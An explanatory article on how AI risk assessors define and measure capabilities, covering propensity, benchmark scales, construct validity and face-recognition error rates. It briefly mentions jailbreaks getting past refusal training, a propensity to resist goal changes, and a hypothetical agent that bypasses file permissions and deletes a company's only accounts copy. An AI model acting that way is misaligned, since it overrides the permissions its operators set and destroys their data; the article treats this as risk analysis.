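# Capabilities in AI Risk Assessment: From Pattern Recognition to Planning

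## What a capability is, and how it differs from knowledge, propensity and access

In AI risk assessment, a capability is something an AI system can do, such as recognising a face, translating a contract or carrying out a multi-step plan. Developers, regulators and outside researchers test for capabilities because many harms require a particular capability. For example, a system that cannot write working code cannot write a working computer virus. How dangerous a system is also depends on what it knows, how it tends to behave and what it has access to, and an assessor who confuses these factors may fix the wrong one.

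*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning a company's staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. The system has the capability to produce excellent allocations when age and gender play no part, but its bias is a propensity that makes its allocations unfair or wasteful. Its knowledge is a separate matter, since it might have detailed information about labour law but none about the certificate a crane driver needs. Its access determines how far a mistake spreads. If the system only drafts a roster, a manager can catch the bias, but if it writes directly to the payroll software, perhaps nobody will check. More training in scheduling would not remove the bias, and the system would still lack the facts about cranes once the bias was gone.

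Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, build distinctions of this kind into a method. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how bad they would be, and the paper adapts the technique to general-purpose AI. It sorts what an assessor should examine into four categories:

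- Capabilities are abilities to perform particular tasks or functions, "from basic pattern recognition to complex reasoning and planning". They include the functions that developers intended and also emergent capabilities (roughly, ones the developers did not train for or did not predict) that could enable harm.
- Domain knowledge is what the system knows about a particular field. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities, biological systems and human psychology are the paper's examples of high-risk fields.
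- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system work and act on the world, such as tools and permissions. Access that nobody meant to provide counts too.
- Impact domains are the places where effects land: individuals, society and the biosphere.

*A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a web page from the PRA for AI project, calls capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances "source aspects" because harm can start from any of them. Harm often requires several of them together. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system, which together could enable a sophisticated attack that would not be possible with only two of them.

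The borders between the categories are partly a matter of choice. The EU's safety and security code for developers of the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of large-scale risk. These include "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" capabilities, which depend heavily on domain knowledge, but the Code has no separate heading for knowledge. It does have a heading for propensities, which Wisakanto and colleagues' four categories lack. The propensities include a tendency to make things up, discriminatory bias and resistance to having one's goals changed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code therefore makes companies look for risk beyond what their models can do.

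### How a model comes to have capabilities

A modern model acquires its capabilities through training, rather than from programmers writing them in line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains how this works in deep learning. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble those in a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training the model processes examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance slightly. In a model trained on images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

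A language model's training examples are text, split into short pieces called tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, and training raises the score of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the original model again.

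Developers therefore choose the data and the training goal but not the resulting skills, which they have to discover by testing. These skills are usually "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it, meaning that the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

What evaluators test also matters. The trained model only turns tokens into scores. Other software must cut up the text, pick the next token and, in many products, add standing instructions, filters, memory and tools. This software is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together are the system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, argue for evaluating the whole system, since that is what people use and its parts may be hard to separate. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to gain intelligence when someone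 builds a better scaffold around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model more narrowly, as the trained core, and treat the scaffold as part of the test conditions. They call this largely a convention, and would count scaffolding as part of the model if every evaluation kept it the same. The choice matters for risk. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the system would lack a harmful capability that the model still had, and a thief who copied the model's weights would get that capability without the filter.

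### When a model has a capability

Testers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, but it can overstate or understate it. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which the language model GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task after an update, when it had mainly changed how it formatted its answers, and the scoring rule could not handle the new format. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a garbled output, so a diagnosis requires many observations.

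Harding and Sharadin ask what a pattern of answers is evidence of, using the example of an imaginary man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer proves little, because Kevin could have guessed correctly or made a mistake in bad light. Even a program that emits random tokens will very occasionally answer a question correctly. On one view, Kevin has the ability if there are some conditions in which he reliably gets the answer right. Harding and Sharadin believe that most people who work on machine learning hold this view about models.

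They think it is too generous. Kevin might have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting the worn vases from the well-kept ones, which happens to give the right answer for this collection. Models do both. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts, such as checking whether the two shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset for testing reasoning about cause and effect.

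Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their "conditional analysis", a model can do a task if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. Roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because they claim nothing about a will or a mind, and their proposed test for trying uses only behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at the task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. For example, a model that is really adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the symbol.

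A model that succeeds only with the right prompt is a harder case, and on this analysis, whether its success shows a capability depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer 57 to any question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model answers correctly, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change, so it was not attempting addition and its success does not show that it can add. If the prompt instead begins with a few solved examples, these mainly get the model to attempt the intended task rather than another one. If it then succeeds reliably, it already had the capability. In Harding and Sharadin's view, prompting the model to reason step by step instead makes success more likely once it is attempting the task. This too draws out an ability the model already had.

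The same reasoning applies to refusals, which an assessor should not mistake for inability. A chatbot that declines to write hate speech may write it after a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around its training. Harding and Sharadin conclude that training on human feedback mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks and leaves its ability to do them intact. Such training changes the model little compared with earlier training, and further training easily undoes its effects.

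The analysis has problems, some of which its authors raise. Training might be so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this puzzle from human cases, such as a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she flails about. One solution is to require that some route to the result be practically available, which for a language model means that it has a real probability of taking that route. The behavioural test also has gaps. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so researchers cannot try a harmless rewording and may have to look inside the model.

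The phrase "some set of test conditions" is the most troublesome part of the definition for risk assessment. Finding one such set proves that the capability exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody can try every prompt and every scaffold. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore describe test results as lower bounds on what a system can do. The standard of reliability also has to change, since a single success may be enough to cause concern for some harmful capabilities, as Harding and Sharadin note.

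### Why propensity needs its own measurement

Burnell and colleagues describe propensity as "not just what the system can do but what it will tend to do". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a capability test cannot also measure propensity, because capability and propensity have different mathematical forms.

For capability, more is better. A standard model from the theory of educational testing gives the probability that a system succeeds on a question as

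P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a says how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and extra ability never hurts.

With a propensity, either too much or too little can spoil the result. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, and neither mistake need come from bad arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an "ideal band" with a lower and an upper limit, and multiply two S-curves together:

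P = A · σ(a(θ − lower)) · σ(a(upper − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. The curve is also steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near one half at each limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capability.

To test this, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. They made the questions easy so that lack of skill would not explain wrong answers. They gave the questions to twelve language models, with instructions ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or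 more. Without any instruction, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, scoring −2.79 on a risk scale whose graded levels run from −3 to +3.

The study also tested whether propensities help predict results on other tests. It used 360 questions with accompanying texts. Half the texts did not contain the answer, so the correct response was to say so. A program predicted which questions each model would get right, first from ratings of the capabilities each question demanded, and then with a rating for ultracrepidarianism added. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average rose by a little under 0.02, from about 0.68. The study then added ratings for three of the propensities (all but the colour preference) to predictions on six existing benchmarks unrelated to propensities. This made no clear difference when the program had trained on questions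 from the same benchmarks. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019, and it appeared for ten of the twelve models.

These gains are small, but they show that propensity carries some information that capability ratings miss, at least on short question-and-answer tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensity to matter more in long tasks where a system acts on its own, but they have not tested that. Instructions also moved the models easily, which suggests a practical difference between measuring capability and measuring propensity. A capability exists if any fair set-up brings it out, but a measured propensity may hold only for the set-up used to measure it. An assessor therefore needs to repeat the propensity measurement under the instructions that the deployed system will run with.

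### Hazards from success and hazards from failure

Assessors care about all these properties because they can lead to harm, and they distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Harm is the damage done. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, the hazard is an AI-induced failure of the power grid, and the harm is the disruption to society from long power cuts.

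Hazards can be divided into two types. A competence-based hazard arises when a system succeeds at something harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A defender would use that skill to repair the software, but an attacker could use it to break in, and a more capable agent would make the attack worse. An incompetence-based hazard arises when a system fails at something that people rely on it to do, as when a medical chatbot invents a dose and a patient takes it.

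One system can pose risks from both its strengths and its weaknesses because capabilities are uneven. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system that is strong at reasoning and planning but weak at understanding side effects and following safety guidelines. It does harm by carrying out an unsafe plan well. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might find the largest files, bypass the permissions that protect them and delete the only copy of a company's accounts, a loss that weaker planning would have prevented.

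Harmful success is harder to test for than failure. Accuracy and robustness scores already catch many failures, because the tester knows the right answer. Testers have no such answer to check harmful success against, because a system may reach its goal in ways that nobody thought to forbid. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harmful success to cause the larger harms. This is a judgement about future systems, not a count of past accidents, but it is a reason not to rely on error rates alone.

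The term "incompetence" can also mislead readers who take it to mean a lack of capability. The staff-assigning system's unfairness is classed as incompetence because the system fails at fair allocation, yet it has all the skill that fair allocation requires. It could get full marks on a test of scheduling ability. To find the fault, a tester would have to vary the workers' age and gender while keeping their qualifications the same, and see whether the roster changes.

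## Scales that grade capabilities from perception to planning

Risk often depends more on how strong a capability is than on whether a system has it at all. A system that can find a bug in a short program is less dangerous than one that can break into a bank's network. Several groups have therefore built scales that grade capabilities by level. Some use written descriptions, others compare a system with people, and one grades the tasks first and then looks at where the system starts to fail. Most aim to produce a capability profile, which shows a system's level on each of several abilities instead of a single score.

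### Level descriptions for risk assessors

Wisakanto and colleagues divide the capabilities in their risk assessment method into five groups, which contain 32 narrower abilities:

- Reasoning includes deductive, inductive and moral reasoning, as well as "pathfinding".
- Agency includes autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent.
- General knowledge structure concerns the form that a system's knowledge takes, such as memory of events, knowledge of procedures and the richness of its world model (its internal picture of how the world works).
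- Environment interaction includes understanding sensors, using software tools and moving physical objects.
- Richness of engagement includes working in several languages and media, and dealing with people's psychology.

Perception is split across groups. Understanding sensors belongs to environment interaction, while handling images or sound alongside text fits best under richness of engagement. Planning comes mainly under reasoning, and the paper's examples of harm from strong reasoning include a massive attack on infrastructure that exploits a system's "impressive planning power". Sticking to a plan for weeks would also require persistence of intent, which counts as agency. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allow such overlaps because real risks often involve several abilities at once, and strict borders between groups could hide those risks.

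The method grades abilities on nine levels. The published example is World Model Richness, which runs as follows:

1. The system has no meaningful ability to model the world.
2. It makes weak predictions about effects in the physical world.
3. It accurately simulates the direct consequences of its own outputs.
4. It builds detailed models that combine several domains.
5. It reasons about alternatives, hypothetical cases and long-term ripple effects.
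6. It models what other intelligent agents believe and what they might do.
7. Its model accurately reflects "the fundamental nature of reality".
8. It extends its model to abstract, transcendent or alternate "planes of existence".
9. It constructs a self-contained model of a world that humans have no access to.

At level 3, a system that runs a warehouse can predict that moving a certain shelf will block an aisle. At level 4 it can combine stock, traffic and weather in one forecast, and at level 5 it can work out what would happen over the next year if a supplier failed. At level 6 it can anticipate how a thief would respond to a new lock. In principle, an examiner could test all these abilities by asking the system for predictions and comparing them with what happens.

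No test could establish levels 7 to 9. To confirm level 7, an examiner would need an independent account of the fundamental nature of reality to check the model against. Accurate predictions would not be enough, since two different theories can predict the same observations. Level 8 concerns planes of existence that nobody can observe. Level 9 excludes human examiners by definition, because anyone who could check the model would also have access to what the model knows. A companion table that grades knowledge of public security and critical systems has a similar problem. Its middle levels describe recognisable expertise, such as analysing weaknesses in infrastructure, but its top level is knowledge beyond humanity's collective understanding.

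The order of the testable levels is also open to question. A chess program anticipates its opponent's replies, which resembles level 6, but lacks the broad world knowledge that level 4 requires.

These faults would be serious in a measuring instrument, but Wisakanto and colleagues use the tables mainly as "intuition pumps", aids that help assessors think of hazards. In their bottleneck analysis, an assessor imagines one ability at the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. The top levels cause few problems here, since an assessor can stop at the highest plausible one. Wisakanto and colleagues openly choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The drawback is that two careful assessors could place the same system on different levels, and the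 descriptions alone would not show who was right.

### The OECD's nine indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measures AI against human abilities. It released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 for policymakers who need to think about jobs and education. Each of the nine indicators has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

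According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Ideally, every level would have a formal test that both people and AI systems could take. Such tests do not exist for many abilities, including creativity and social interaction, so the experts filled the gaps with their own judgement.

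The first ratings describe the best systems of November 2024 and are now historical. The table lists each rating alongside a limitation described at the time in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Indicator | Level in November 2024 | Limitation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception in language models; basic problem solving in social robots |
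| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too unreliable for level 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models alone only reached level 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble judging their own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or in the target object |
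| Manipulation | 2 | Mostly confined to controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | No reliable multi-step tasks or collaboration with people |

For each of the nine abilities, the experts rated the best system they knew of, whatever its type, so no single system had all nine levels. They based the 3 for creativity on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, and the 2 for problem solving on specialised software for tasks such as planning deliveries.

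The ratings are also hard to compare across scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels of each scale and what remained on the upper ones, which helps explain why every rating came out as 2 or 3. A 3 for vision and a 3 for language do not mean that the two abilities were equally close to human level. Related abilities also sit at different levels on different scales. Language models stop hallucinating, or making things up, only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD admits that later versions may need to harmonise these placements.

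The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said that the indicators' ratings had to be revised to cover the systems of 2025, and promised updated scales for early 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has since used the indicators to compare the abilities of AI systems with those that occupations require. It found the smallest gap in administrative work and routine information processing, and the largest in work that depends on judgement, understanding people and taking responsibility. Users of these results need to check the date of the underlying ratings, because old ratings make occupations look further from automation than they are.

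### Google DeepMind's human percentiles

Google DeepMind also compares AI with people, but through test scores rather than expert ratings. Its 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. The framework grades systems on both how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Its highest level requires a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks. The OECD objects that such definitions are too abstract to measure in practice.

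In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to measure capabilities that lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They treat planning as separate from reasoning and place it under executive functions, along with resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

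The proposed test has three steps. Examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Examiners then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should be representative of the population, except that everyone in it has completed secondary school. Finally, examiners calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might beat 95% of the sample on memory and 30% on social cognition.

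Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on some of the ten faculties, so they would expect it to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. The second beats the median on all ten. The third beats everyone in the sample on all ten, but they would still want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability. They also note that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

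A percentile is easy to understand and does not rely on an expert's opinion of the system, but it depends on who is in the sample, which limits its use for assessing risk. If a system reasons about biology better than 99% of adults with a secondary education, that does not show whether it could help a trained virologist. The scale also cannot measure further progress once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

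### ADeLe and the demands of a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) grade the tasks before they grade the system, so that they can explain why a model fails on some questions and predict how it will do on new ones. Their set of graded questions is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a name now used for the whole method. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

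The method starts with 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person, since both make it harder. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its written guide describes levels up to "5+", with three example tasks per level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is primary school, level 3 is high school, level 4 is undergraduate study and level 5 is graduate study or beyond. Each question gets a level on every scale. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers.

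Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the results, they asked five people to grade a sample and agree on the levels. The correlation between GPT-4o's levels and the group's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. Their worked example measures the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. A model might fail a question that needs a little physics and very difficult logic because of the logic, so the researchers kept only questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. The model answered 62% of the remaining questions, about 3,800 in all, correctly. They plotted its success rate at each level of demand and fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve introduced in the previous section. The curve fell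 through 50% at a demand of 4.3, so the model's ability is 4.3.

The 62% average depends on the mix of questions, but the ability score of 4.3 should not. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they repeated the 699 level-5 questions 500 times each, the average would fall below 40%, while the success rate at level 5, the curve and the ability score would stay the same. The ability score also does not depend on which other models took the test, whereas in many older statistical methods, adding new models changes every model's score.

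A model with an ability of 4.3 can fail questions below level 4.3 and succeed on questions above it. In the formula P = σ(a(θ − b)), θ is 4.3 and b is the demand of the question. If the steepness a were 1, an illustrative value, the model would succeed on about 79% of questions at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. A hospital that wanted 90% reliability would have to use it only for questions no harder than about level 2.1. An assessor worried about a harmful task at level 5 would have little reason to be reassured that the task is above the model's ability, because the model would still succeed about a third of the time.

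To test whether the scales could predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model. The program estimated the chance that the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers scored these predictions using AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random estimates score 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

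On new questions from familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels scored 0.84 on average. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question text did equally well, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model assessed, while the demand-level method took four seconds on an ordinary processor. On types of task missing from the training data, the demand levels scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.75, still well ahead of the alternatives. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

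These are good results for such a simple program, and they suggest that the scales capture something general about difficulty. But with a score of 0.75, the program still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. That may be good enough for choosing which model should answer a question, but not for guaranteeing that a model will never succeed at something dangerous. The drop was largest for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail, and to benchmarks whose demands overlap too little.

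The shortage of hard questions has become more pressing. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses ADeLe results for 21 models and finds that at least one model has passed level 5 on every scale. No question in the set has a level above 5, so scores above 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. The difference between a 6 and a 7 therefore reflects more about how rarely a model makes mistakes on questions that are easy for it than about what it can do on harder ones.

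### Is there a single ladder?

Wisakanto and colleagues define capabilities as ranging from pattern recognition to planning, which suggests that systems acquire them in order of difficulty. If systems did, one number would be enough to grade them, because an assessor who knew that a system could plan could also assume that it perceived well.

Some evidence supports a single scale, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some widely used measures rely on this pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In a reply to other approaches, Zhou and colleagues, writing as the ADeLe Team, agree that time is informative and include task length among their own scales. But they argue that a single dimension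 explains and predicts much less than several do.

In their results, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Scores for logic and mathematics rose sharply in reasoning models, including small ones that developers had "distilled", or trained to imitate a larger model. A small reasoning model can therefore beat a large ordinary model at logic but do worse on history. Unexpectedly, reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

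People's sense of what is simple can also mislead them about machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and people find it hard.

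The OECD's 2024 ratings fit the paradox only in part. Object handling and robotic intelligence were at level 2, below language at level 3. But vision was also at level 3, and problem solving was at level 2. By then, the clearest lag was in physical action rather than vision, if levels on different scales can be compared at all. Burnell and colleagues account for the general point by asking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, as well as tasks that test the limits of human ability.

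In risk assessment, a high level on one ability does not guarantee the abilities that people think of as more basic. A robot might plan an efficient route through a hospital but fail to notice a glass door. The frameworks also classify planning differently. Wisakanto and colleagues put it under reasoning, Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions, and ADeLe has no separate scale for it. ADeLe's first version also leaves out most of perception, because all its questions are text.

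Another problem is that ADeLe works least well for models with uneven abilities, which profiles should help to reveal. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences such as mathematics, but only 1 in natural sciences. The model fails a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences because it does not know the chemistry. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal sciences, since that is the question's highest demand, and leaves the question out when it calculates the natural science score, even though the model's weakness is in natural sciences.

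The same analysis suggests that unevenness may be less of a barrier to progress. Scores rose on all the scales, mostly in a straight line and with no sign of levelling off. During 2023 and 2024, the best models passed good students aged 13 and 14 on every ability for which the data allowed a comparison. If these trends continued, even a model's weakest abilities would eventually exceed those of the best humans. The analysts call their evidence mild because the tests involved only text and gave the models no tools. Weaknesses in physical action or in long independent tasks would not have shown up.

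### Does a test measure what it names?

All of these scales depend on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study traits they cannot observe directly, such as extraversion. A mathematics test made up of long stories might actually measure reading. A system's high score would then reflect its reading ability but be mislabeled as mathematical ability.

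The ADeLe Team used their scales to check 14 benchmarks. For each one, they compared the abilities its designers said it measured with the abilities its questions tested over a range of difficulty. The highest score was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench, and nine of the 14 scored zero. The percentages match the number of abilities that were both claimed and found, divided by the number that were either claimed or found. One Chinese civil service exam, for example, was supposed to test logical reasoning but also relied considerably on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time had questions so similar in difficulty that they could hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

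When a benchmark scores zero, an assessor should not read a result like "logical reasoning: 80%" as a measurement of logical reasoning. The benchmark may still be a good test of a useful mixture of abilities, and the zero depends on the ADeLe Team's own categories.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) takes a statistical approach. Kearns argues that people who use a model care whether it can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Any one benchmark may contain wrong answers or questions that leaked into the training data, but it should be possible to estimate the underlying ability from many benchmarks. Kearns compares two existing ways of doing this and finds a fault in each.

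Social scientists use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why certain scores rise and fall together. In language models, the largest factor often mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size and can be adapted to work from benchmark scores. Scaling laws ignore errors in the benchmarks, so the abilities they estimate are hard to interpret and fit the existing tests too closely.

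Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. Size influences a model's capabilities, and the capabilities then influence its scores, with some allowance for error:

size → capabilities → benchmark scores + error

He tested the model on a large collection of results from a public leaderboard. It fitted the data better than factor analysis, on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling-law approach. This weakens the case for a single ladder, because part of what looks like general ability may be that larger systems do better at most things. In practice, the model is harder to apply because it requires each system's size as an input, and developers do not always publish it.

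The ADeLe Team's more basic objection to factor analysis is that it can only find abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a group has an ability, or none does, the analysis can't detect it. The population of AI models also changes every few months, whereas human abilities have a stable structure. The team believe that this, along with narrow sets of benchmarks, explains why researchers disagree about the number of underlying abilities. An analysis led by Burnell in 2023 found three, David Ilić found one in the same year, and Epoch AI later found two. The team therefore choose their abilities in advance.

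Critics could object that a list of scales chosen in advance is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues reply that the initial choice matters little if researchers then test how well it predicts real results. This is a fair standard, and ADeLe's predictions on new tasks partly meet it. But a scale can predict well even if its label is wrong. A scale called "critical thinking" could help to predict failure because long or unusual questions score highly on it. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by grading length and unusualness separately. They also report that just six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, which is evidence against a single scale of ability but gives little support for exactly 18 separate abilities.

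The ADeLe Team criticise the OECD for relying on experts to assign levels instead of calculating them from test results, though they accept that its approach is simpler and may suit policymakers. The OECD argues that many advanced abilities have no adequate tests and would have to be left out without expert judgement. It also argues that human abilities change slowly, which gives its scales a fixed point of comparison even as benchmarks are replaced.

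Burnell and colleagues treat construct validity as one of the main sources of uncertainty in their own profiles. They propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one format does not determine the result. They also insist that a cognitive profile cannot replace a test of the actual job. A company that wants an AI system to dispatch ambulances should test it on that task, even if it scores well on attention and planning.

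## Perception and pattern recognition, and the harms they enable

Face recognition is one of the simpler AI capabilities, and a system that has it may be unable to do anything else. It can still cause serious harm, because recognition is cheap, fast and easy to repeat over millions of cases. One police face search system in Florida held more than 38.5 million images in 2022 and processes over 8,000 searches a month, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. At that scale, even a tiny error rate can affect many people. Even an error-free system can do harm if its owner uses it to track people who have done nothing wrong.

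### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. For example, a classifier for chest X-rays takes in an image and produces a score for pneumonia. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every X-ray that scores above it.

Face recognition uses scores too, but the program usually hasn't been trained on photographs of the people it has to recognise. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that a neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, which holds information related to identity. The program compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. The three researchers work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests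 face recognition algorithms from around the world.

The program can link photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to link two photographs of the same person (a miss). A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. The right balance depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, she can try again. NIST points out that in a police search, a false match puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

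Searching a large database multiplies the false matches. Suppose that a program wrongly matches 1 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. That may be good enough for a phone, which compares each face with only one stored template. But a search of 10 million faces involves 10 million comparisons:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

On average, the search returns about 100 wrong candidates. Even if the program finds the right person, he is only one of about 101 candidates. To average one wrong candidate in every ten searches, the owner would need a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, and the stricter threshold would make the program miss the right person more often. This calculation assumes that the program compares the photograph with every face separately. Some search programs work differently, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* recommends measuring their errors in actual searches.

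The reliability of a match also depends on the base rate, which here means how often the person being searched for is in the database at all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for this. They use it for linking online accounts, but it applies to any search:

share of matches that are correct = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which the person is in the database. In those searches, T is how often the program finds the right person, and W is how often it picks someone else. F is how often it returns a match when the person is not in the database.

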